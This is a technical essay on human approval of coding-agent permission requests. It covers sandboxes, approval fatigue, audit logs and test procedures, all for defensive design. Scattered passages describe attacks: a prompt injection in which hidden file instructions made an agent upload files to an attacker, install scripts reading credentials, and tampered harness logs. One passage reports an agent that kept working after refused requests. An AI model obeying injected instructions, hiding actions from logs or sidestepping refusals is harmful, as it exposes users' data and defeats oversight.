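Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes Anthropic data consistent with a more deliberate change in how users supervise the agent. New Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The Decoder's news report on the same data, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that they didn't intervene much more often. The increase in interruptions may be smaller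 than it looks, because a turn with automatic approval can contain more actions. Watching and interrupting is also a poor substitute for approval if a command can upload a key in under a second.

### What sandboxes save

A sandbox reduces the number of approval requests by letting routine commands run without them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports 84% fewer permission prompts with sandboxing in the company's internal use. The baseline was Claude Code's ordinary permission system at the time, which asked before file changes and most commands, so there were many prompts to remove. Anthropic doesn't give the number of prompts, the number of people, or the period covered.

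At Cursor, Betts and colleagues found that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They don't explain what counted as a stop or whether the two groups did similar work. Users who chose the sandbox may also have had different habits from those who didn't.

The two figures can't show that Claude Code's sandbox is better than Cursor's. The companies counted different things in different products, and each used its own product's level of prompting as the baseline. Cursor users who had already allowed many commands to run without a sandbox would have had fewer stops for the sandbox to remove.

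Neither figure measures harm prevented. A sandbox that allowed every action would cut prompts by 100% without protecting anything. A good sandbox mostly removes prompts the user would have approved anyway, which saves time but doesn't by itself stop a bad command. Any safety benefit would come from the limits on commands that run without a prompt and from any extra care people take with the remaining requests.

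### How people answer requests

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. These rates don't show that users were careless, because if 99% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Measuring how carefully users review requests requires some whose right answer is known, as in the tester experiment.

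#### A survey of 203 coding-agent users

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% often did so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. A code reviewer can look at a finished change and return to it later, but someone approving a command has to predict its effects in the middle of a task, and those effects may never appear in the code.

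Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. Training based on incident stories therefore looks like a weak remedy for approval fatigue, although the survey can't show what such training would do.

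These answers are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people review less closely as requests accumulate, but they list that as a hypothesis for later work.

#### What practitioners say they read

Salerno and colleagues asked 107 of their survey respondents about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

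Many people sensibly give some requests more attention than others. About 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. The same person can therefore read a request to delete a folder but approve the tenth request to run a test without reading it. One interviewee was quite concerned about permissions at first, then "stopped caring" because the agent kept asking for similar ones. That could be fatigue, trust or both, and the interviewee may not know which.

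#### The Scale X game

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game on the site Scale X in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three.

Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as an attempt to delete the whole disk, but they missed 35% of attempts to read credentials and other files outside the task. They did worst on `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% of players approved. The name sounds harmless, but the command runs whatever the project has defined as "analyze", in this case a script that sent data to an outside server. The game showed the script in the agent's log, just above the prompt, so most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand what the script would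 do.

Players also blocked safe commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, an ordinary way to clear old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, far more than developers usually see, and players knew they were being tested. Both should make people more suspicious than they would be in normal work, where hundreds of harmless requests may separate two dangerous ones. But the time limit encouraged haste, and players had no real files to lose. The one-in-three miss rate is useful for comparing types of command, but it doesn't measure how often developers miss threats at work. Miss rates also rose towards the end of a game, which could be due to fatigue or a last rush for points.

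### What browser warnings showed

Researchers studied the same problem in web browsers long before coding agents existed. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues cite, mainly found that changing a warning's appearance reduces habituation, the weakening of people's response to a warning they see repeatedly. A harness could therefore make a request for full escalation look quite different from a request for one folder. If every prompt were red and urgent, though, people would presumably get used to that too.

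In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied the timing of permission warnings by scanning people's brains as they responded to them, sometimes in the middle of a memory task. When a warning interrupted the task, activity fell in a brain region involved in memory, and a larger fall predicted that people would disregard the warning. When the warning came right after the task, activity in that region was about the same as when people had no other task.

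The researchers then tested a browser warning online. Professional Security's *Messages that pop up* reports that 87% of people disregarded the warning if it appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid more attention after a video finished or while waiting for a page to load. The work had some practical influence. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* reports that developers of the Chrome Cleanup Tool, a security message in Chrome for Windows, planned to improve its timing.

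Ignoring a permission request is safer than ignoring many browser warnings, because the command stays blocked until somebody answers. But the user wants the command to run, and refusing may mean more work. Allowing the command is the fastest way to dismiss the prompt and get the result. In *Options, Not Clicks*, a study of agent permissions by Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said before the experiment that they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

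### Whether requests after a block get more attention

There are good reasons to expect users to review requests more carefully when they come only after a block. Such requests are fewer, because the sandbox has already let routine commands run. Someone approving them by hand would have seen 720 prompts for the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot. Each request also concerns something the sandbox refused, such as an attempt to read `~/.aws`, which gives the reviewer a fact to check. When every command needs approval, most prompts concern actions the sandbox would have permitted. Surveyed practitioners also reported that unexpected requests get closer checks.

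A block comes when the user wants the task finished. The agent may have worked for 20 minutes and need only one more permission, and a refusal could waste that time. The request may also interrupt someone who has moved on to other work, and Jenkins and colleagues found that warnings were least effective in that situation. The sandbox itself can make people relax. Three interviewees in Salerno and colleagues' study paid less attention to requests when the agent ran in a controlled environment. Less attention is reasonable for actions inside the sandbox but dangerous for a request to leave it.

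False alarms add to approval fatigue. If a harness mistakes failed tests for sandbox blocks, as early versions of Codex did, users learn that approving its requests for more access rarely matters. Even when the sandbox did block a command, the command usually needed something ordinary, such as a package cache.

Requests after a block therefore deserve more attention than routine prompts, but no study described here tests whether users give it. That probably depends on what the user is doing when the request appears. A user who is watching the agent and waiting for an answer is in much the same position as someone waiting for a page to load, unlike a user who is writing an email. If the harness reruns blocked commands, it can hold the request until the user returns to the agent's window, since no process is waiting. It can't delay the request as freely if it has paused a network connection.

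### The cost of 720 requests

At ten seconds each, a person would need two hours to answer all 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot. If seven of the requests should be refused and the person misses a third of those, about two dangerous requests would get through.

This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- *720 requests.* Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative, and the number depends on the work and the sandbox's policy.
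- *Seven that should be refused.* This is the number that OpenAI's reviewing model refused. Some of those may have been harmless, and the model may have approved others that it should have stopped.
- *Ten seconds each.* This is a round number chosen for simple arithmetic, and a careful check of an unfamiliar path would probably take longer.
- *One third missed.* This comes from the Scale X game, with its unusually high share of threats. In the example, only about 1% of requests are dangerous.

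Other studies give quite different results for the same 720 requests:

| Basis for the time and miss rate | Time per request | Total time | Dangerous requests approved, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 s | 2 h | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: conventional prompt | 16.3 s | 3 h 16 min | 3.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: full log in time order | 38.6 s | 7 h 43 min | 2.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues: same facts, organised around the consequence | 33.2 s | 6 h 38 min | 1.7 |
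| Anthropic's paid testers | Not given | Unknown | 6.0 |

The times from Hossain and colleagues are medians, so a few very slow decisions would make the real totals higher. Ten seconds also looks optimistic for anyone who reads the evidence. The participants faced an even mix of good and bad requests, so a miss rate of a third looks low for people who see mostly harmless prompts.

Spread over 20 working days, the two hours come to 36 requests and six minutes a day, although the interruptions would take more time than that. Approving dangerous requests is a more serious problem. If each of the seven dangerous requests independently has a one-in-three chance of being approved, the chance that at least one is approved is 94%. Even a reviewer who misses only one in ten has about a 52% chance of approving at least one. For access to cloud credentials, where one mistake may be enough to cause harm,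 a firm denial in the sandbox is much better than relying on the reviewer's attention.

### Reducing the number of requests

Removing harmless requests always saves time, but it improves safety only if people read the remaining ones more carefully. If a harness halves the 720 requests and the user still misses a third of the seven dangerous ones, about two get through.

#### Grouping related requests

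A harness can combine several access requests into one prompt, such as those for the cache folder and the registry that `npm install` needs. The user then makes one decision about a recognisable task instead of two about technical details. Anthropic's figures give some support for this approach. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they clearly engage with plans. However, they may reject a plan because they dislike the design or want a feature done differently, so the gap doesn't show how many more dangerous actions they would catch.

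Hossain and colleagues tested a related idea by organising the facts behind a request around its overall effect. For example, the prompt explained that an attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People approved 24.2% of bad requests with this version, compared with 32.5% when the same facts were in time order, and were about five seconds faster. After adjustment, the difference in bad approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

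Grouping can also hide a bad request among good ones. If a prompt lists the cache, the registry and the cloud credentials with a single "allow" button, a user in a hurry will grant all three. Each item needs its own control, and sensitive access should get a separate prompt.

#### Removing duplicates

If a user has already allowed writes to `~/.npm` for the session, another request for the same access wastes their attention. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a tool that stores the limits of each approval, such as a folder or an email recipient, and prompts the user again only when an action goes beyond them. In their 16-person study, 41.9% of the agent's tool calls needed no prompt because earlier approvals covered them.

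People were also more willing to give a lasting approval when it had a clear limit. They chose lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when "Always Allow" covered everything a tool could do. The researchers supplied the tasks and the tool, so the benefit in ordinary work could be quite different.

A request should count as a duplicate only if it is for the same access, because the same tool can do very different things. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real agent sessions, in which 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, while permanently approving the whole tool would have let them all through. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project later deleted a folder in another.

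Claude Code has a simpler aid, the `/fewer-permission-prompts` command. According to *Permission prompts*, it searches past sessions for safe commands that caused repeated prompts, such as `git status`, and proposes a list to allow. This is useful as long as the user reads the list. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference, so past approvals alone shouldn't create a rule.

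#### Limiting the number of requests

A harness could limit how many times an agent can ask for more access, say to ten per session. This would also prevent a hijacked agent from wearing the user down with harmless requests before making a harmful one. The evidence for such a limit is weak. Anthropic's testers caught very little after 50 prompts, which suggests that further prompts offer little protection, but the study didn't test a limit. The existing limits in Codex and Claude Code count refusals, so an agent whose requests are all approved never reaches them.

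Automatically approving requests past the limit would be dangerous, and refusing them may lead the agent to look for another route. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. A more sensible design would stop the agent at the limit and show the user which resources it keeps requesting. For example, ten requests for package servers in an hour probably mean that the policy doesn't fit the project.

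#### Widening the default sandbox

Letting commands run freely within set limits has the best evidence for reducing prompts, since both the 84% and 40% figures come from this approach. Betts and colleagues found that internet access was the most common reason Cursor's sandboxed agents asked to leave the sandbox. Allowing a few well-known package registries by default should therefore remove a good share of the remaining requests. It would also let every command do whatever those hosts allow, including publishing a package if the user's credentials are available.

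In the example of 720 requests, a wider sandbox could let more dangerous actions through even though the user has fewer requests to review. Suppose the new default removes 600 requests but lets one of the seven dangerous actions run without a prompt. The user now has 120 requests to answer, six of them dangerous, which takes 20 minutes instead of two hours. If the user still misses a third of the dangerous requests, two get through. With the one that needed no approval, the total is three, up from 2.3. The wider sandbox is safer only if the user misses fewer than 22% of the six.

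If the new default covers none of the seven dangerous actions, nothing gets worse and the user saves 100 minutes. The share of requests that are dangerous also rises from about 1% to 6%, which may encourage the user to read them more closely. A team can get close to this result by adding only the specific hosts and folders its routine work uses.

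## Keeping an audit trail and measuring the design

The 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot came from OpenAI's own agents. Another team can get figures for its agents only if its harness records each request and what followed. Investigators need the same records after an incident. If a cloud key leaks, the records can show whether `npm install` could have read the file that held the key, and whether anyone approved that access.

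For each escalation request, an auditor should be able to reconstruct:

- *The policy in force.* This includes saved approvals and the harness's version, since defaults change between versions.
- *The blocked operation.* The record needs the path or host, the time, and the evidence for the block, which may be a proxy log or only an error message.
- *The request as displayed.* A user who saw a question about downloading packages didn't knowingly approve writes to the whole home directory, whatever the permissions field contained.
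- *Who answered.* For a person, this is usually an account name. For a reviewing model, it is the model's version, its instructions and its rationale.
- *The scope granted.* This covers the resources, the commands and the expiry.
- *The command that ran.* The auditor needs its exact arguments and directory, and whether the sandbox was on.
- *The result.* This means the exit code, any further blocks and, ideally, the files that changed.

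*Guarded Commits* (2026), a proposal for recording approvals in AI workflows, points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved or which version of the policy applied. In the proposed design, the software checks a structured approval record against the pending action just before carrying it out, so the record can prevent a mistake as well as help explain one.

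*AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the IETF standards body, lists minimum audit fields for AI agents, including the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action, the decision and an identifier that links related events. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that a later version of the list still omits the arguments that determine an action's effect. For `npm install`, the audit record could therefore leave out `--ignore-scripts`, which determines whether the packages' install scripts run.

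### A sample record for the registry request

This record covers the second block in the invented `npm install` example, when the sandbox refuses the connection to the package registry. The identifiers and times are also invented, and a real record would contain full hashes.

```json
{
  "task": "task-4",
  "policy": {"file_version": "a41c9e", "effective_hash": "7be02f",
             "harness": "2.3.1"},
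  "block": {"id": "block-52", "run": "run-2",
            "time": "2026-12-01T10:02:11Z", "operation": "connect",
            "target": "registry.npmjs.org:443", "evidence": "proxy"},
  "request": {"id": "request-17", "block": "block-52",
              "shown_at": "2026-12-01T10:02:12Z",
              "text": "Let npm install connect to registry.npmjs.org for one run?",
              "agent_reason": "npm needs to download the project's packages."},
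  "decision": {"request": "request-17", "answer": "approved",
               "by": "user:alice", "answered_at": "2026-12-01T10:02:21Z"},
  "grant": {"id": "grant-9", "request": "request-17",
            "access": "connect registry.npmjs.org:443", "valid_for": "run-3"},
  "rerun": {"id": "run-3", "command": ["npm", "install"],
            "directory": "/home/alice/shop", "sandbox": "on",
            "grants": ["grant-8", "grant-9"],
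            "exit_code": 0, "blocks": ["block-53"]}
}
```

An auditor can follow the identifiers in either direction. `block-52` happened during `run-2` and led to `request-17`. Alice's approval created `grant-9`, which was valid only for `run-3`. `grant-8` is the earlier permission to write to the cache. If `run-3` listed a grant with no approved request, either the log would be incomplete or the harness would have given access that nobody approved.

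`block-53` is the install script's attempt to read the cloud credentials. The installation still returned 0, so the record would look routine without that last field.

`task-4` points to the user's original instruction, which helps an auditor judge whether the access served the task. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, also argues that an audit has to connect the user's intent with the authorisation and the action. The harness should write each part of the record as it happens, because a crash during the rerun could otherwise erase the record of the approval too.

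### What a policy and a decision log can prove

An up-front policy shows what a command could have done. A decision log shows what access the agent requested and what the reviewer granted. To find out what the command did with that access, the auditor needs records of the run, such as proxy logs and a list of changed files.

The policy is most useful for proving that something didn't happen. If the sandbox was on for every run in March and always denied reads of `~/.aws`, no command read the credentials unless the sandbox failed. An auditor can conclude this without examining thousands of commands.

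The decision log is more useful for explaining exceptions, such as why one developer's npm can write outside the project. But it doesn't record actions the sandbox already allowed, such as `npm publish` when the policy permits the registry.

Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's configuration includes an approval step, but that doesn't show whether any email went out without approval. One delivered email with no matching approval in a complete log disproves the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor needs a record of every email and a valid approval for each. Similarly, a team that claims a person approved every command run outside the sandbox needs a list of those commands from a source other than the approval log.

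A log can list every connection without revealing a theft. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work. Hidden instructions in a file caused Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because `api.anthropic.com was an approved host`, so a log of hostnames would have shown only a permitted connection. An auditor would also have needed to know which account received the files to detect the theft.

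### Working out the effective policy for a given date

Every permanent approval changes what commands can do but may leave the team's policy file unchanged. After a few weeks, twenty developers who share one written policy can have twenty different sets of permissions in their tools.

Here is an invented history for a harness that can save both narrow grants and command rules:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
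| 1 March | The team's policy allows writes in the project, blocks the network and denies reads of `~/.aws` |
| 3 March | Alice permanently allows `registry.npmjs.org` |
| 10 March | Alice permanently allows writes to `~/.npm` |
| 12 March | Alice lets every command that begins with `npm run` run outside the sandbox |
| 20 March | Alice deletes the `npm run` rule |

On 15 March, the policy file still blocks the network and denies access to the credentials. In practice, commands can reach the registry and write to the npm cache, and any command that begins with `npm run` has all of Alice's access, including access to the credentials. Someone who looked only at the settings on 25 March would wrongly conclude that no command could have read the credentials on the 15th.

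For commands in the sandbox, the effective policy *E* on date *t* is:

*E*(*t*) = (*W*(*t*) ∪ *G*(*t*)) − *D*(*t*)

*W* is the access the written policy allows. *G* is the access from saved approvals still in force on that date, and *D* is the access that stays forbidden whatever anyone approves. Rules for full escalation need a separate list, because the sandbox's denials don't apply to commands that match those rules.

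An auditor can work this out as follows:

1. *Recover the written policy.* Version control can supply an old file, but several files may apply at once. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains that Codex combines the user's settings with those in a trusted project, and that the project file closest to the working directory takes precedence. A command-line option can also change the settings for one run without changing any file.
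2. *Add the saved approvals.* The auditor needs the date when each one began and ended, so the log has to record deletions as well as additions.
3. *Add temporary grants.* To examine a particular run, the auditor includes approvals for that run and its session.
4. *Apply the product's rules of precedence.* These should come from the version installed on that date.
5. *Compare the answer with the sandbox's own logs.* If the sandbox blocked something that *E* allows, the auditor has probably missed a setting.

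It is much easier for the harness to calculate the effective policy at the start of each run and store a copy. In the sample record, `effective_hash` identifies that copy. A team can also track the differences between the written and effective policies. There are three on 15 March, but the `npm run` rule matters far more than the other two, so a count alone would be a poor warning.

### Protecting the log

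A hash chain is a common way to protect a log. Each entry includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the previous entry, so later edits break the chain. But a valid chain doesn't show that the entries were true or complete when the harness wrote them.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's harness leave out or invent material as it wrote its log. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. Harnesses can also leave gaps accidentally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs with one model because it rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

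To remedy this, Dai and colleagues tested a second log, written by a component outside the harness. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In a separate test without the second log, their best reader noticed only about half of the alterations. For the registry request, a proxy on the company's network could keep the second log. Every connection to the registry should then match a grant or a policy entry in the harness's records.

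Few tools offer an approval record that a third party can verify. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes in October and found none that did. The audit did not include Codex, Claude Code or Cursor.

The agent's commands must not be able to edit the log. By default, Codex keeps session transcripts in `~/.codex/sessions`, which is normally outside the project, where commands in its default sandbox can't write. A command with full escalation can change them, though, and those are the commands an auditor most needs to check. Sending events promptly to a server that accepts new entries but not edits would solve much of this. Codex sends events in batches and sends any remaining ones when it shuts down, so a crash could still lose the latest events.

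According to Anthropic, a repository's settings can't redirect Claude Code's exported logs, but they can turn them off unless someone has set that option elsewhere, such as in the company's managed settings. Administrators should therefore set both the log destination and the option that turns logging on.

### Secrets and retention

Command lines sometimes contain secrets. If an agent runs `curl -H "Authorization: Bearer abc123"`, every log that stores the command holds a copy of the access token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can become a valuable target, because it may also contain personal data and the user's full task.

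Replacing only the token with a label such as `[TOKEN-1]` is better than removing the whole command, because the host and options still show what the user approved. If the auditor has to confirm that two runs used the same token, the harness can store a keyed hash, which requires a secret key to calculate. An attacker could often recover a short password from an ordinary hash by guessing. The harness should remove secrets before it saves anything, since cleaning the central log leaves the copy on the user's machine.

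Teams should also keep some logs longer than others. OpenAI keeps its compliance logs for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer have to download them continuously. But a permanent approval may remain in force for years. A team should keep the record of that approval for as long as it is in force, and perhaps for a year afterwards. It can usually delete full command output much sooner.

### What Codex and Claude Code keep

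Codex and Claude Code record parts of this information in different places. OpenAI's *Governance* describes the compliance logs available to enterprise customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both document telemetry, a stream of events that a team can send to its own server.

| Record | Relevant contents | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex session transcripts | The agent's session and any Auto-review sessions | The user can edit or delete them |
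| Codex telemetry | Approval decisions, command results and the proxy's decisions | Off by default |
| OpenAI compliance logs | Prompts, responses, user, time and model | They omit use through an API key |
| Claude Code tracing | Time spent waiting for permission, separate from the command's running time | Off by default, and hides command details unless the team enables them |

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* includes the answer and whether it came from the user or the configuration in its summary of the decision event, but doesn't list the prompt text or the operation the sandbox blocked. A team that relies on this event alone could count approvals but couldn't tell what people thought they were approving.

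OpenAI uses Codex's logs in its own investigations. Ordinary security software can report that a process started or a file changed, but not why. When that software flags something unusual, an AI agent checks the logs for the user's original request, the approvals and the network decisions, then passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to measure how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts.

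### A test procedure

To test a design, a team needs tasks for which it has written down the right answer before the agent starts:

- *Ordinary commands that need extra access*, such as `npm install` with an empty cache. The answer key lists the exact folders and hosts that each task needs.
- *Ordinary failures*, such as a failed unit test, a search with no matches or a rejected `git push`. More access wouldn't help with any of these.
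- *Requests that the reviewer should refuse*, such as one to let an install script read cloud credentials or upload the project to an unfamiliar host. The credentials should be fake, and the host should be a test server that the team controls.

The procedure has five steps:

1. *Keep the conditions the same.* The team fixes the versions of the harness, model and policy, and restores the same files before each run. It repeats each task several times, because a model may choose different commands.
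2. *Approve and refuse the same request.* *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) pairs the two answers in this way, starting from the same state. After a refusal, the action must not happen. After an approval, the agent should complete exactly what the reviewer allowed. The paper gives the example of an agent that carries out only one of two approved cancellations and then asks for approval again.
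3. *Check the real effects.* The team inspects the files and the test server's log instead of relying on the agent's account.
4. *Test the reviewers separately.* People answer a realistic mix of requests without knowing which ones are traps. A simple baseline, such as approving everything, gives their results some context. Zhao reports a benchmark for finding agent configurations with too much access, in which a set of security rules scored 0.65 out of 1. That is less impressive than it sounds, because flagging every configuration scored 0.60.
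5. *Test the audit.* The team deletes an approval record and checks whether the auditor notices the gap or wrongly reports that everything was in order.

### Measures and an invented result

The team can then calculate:

- *Detection errors:* the share of real blocks that the harness missed, and the share of ordinary failures that it treated as blocks.
- *Requests per task:* all requests divided by all tasks, including tasks that needed none.
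- *Excess access:* the share of tasks in which a command received access that the answer key doesn't list.
- *Wrong approvals:* the share of requests that the reviewer should have refused but approved.
- *Wrong refusals:* the share of requests that the reviewer should have approved but refused.
- *Time to answer:* the median time from showing the request to receiving an answer. The slowest answers need a separate figure, because a few overnight waits can disappear in a median.
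- *Tasks completed:* the share that the agent finished correctly. For an ordinary failure, this means identifying the real cause.

Suppose a team runs 40 tasks under each of three designs. Twenty tasks each need one folder and one host, and ten fail for ordinary reasons. The other ten each need one cache folder, and then an install script tries to read fake credentials that the task doesn't require.

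| Invented results | Narrow grants after a block | Full escalation after a block | Up-front policy, no requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real blocks missed | 3 of 60 | 0 of 30 | Not measured |
| Ordinary failures treated as blocks | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Not measured |
| Requests per task | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tasks with excess access | 4 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Wrong approvals: requests for the credentials | 2 of 7 | No such requests | No requests |
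| Tasks in which a script read the credentials | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong refusals | 2 of 50 | 1 of 30 | No requests |
| Median time to answer | 12 s | 9 s | No requests |
| Tasks completed | 38 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Full escalation completed the most tasks, with fewer requests and quicker answers than narrow grants. It also had no wrong approvals by this count, because no request mentioned the credentials. But the scripts read the credentials in all ten tasks, after the reviewer had let the commands leave the sandbox to use a cache folder. Measuring excess access reveals this problem, as does checking the real effects.

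The up-front policy protected the credentials every time, but it left out a host that nine tasks needed. It also gave 24 tasks access that only other tasks used, which is normal when tasks share one policy.

A test this small can reveal a serious fault, but it can't measure how often a rare one occurs. With two wrong approvals in seven requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Even if reviewers refused 300 dangerous requests in a row, the team could conclude only that the rate of wrong approvals was probably below 1%.
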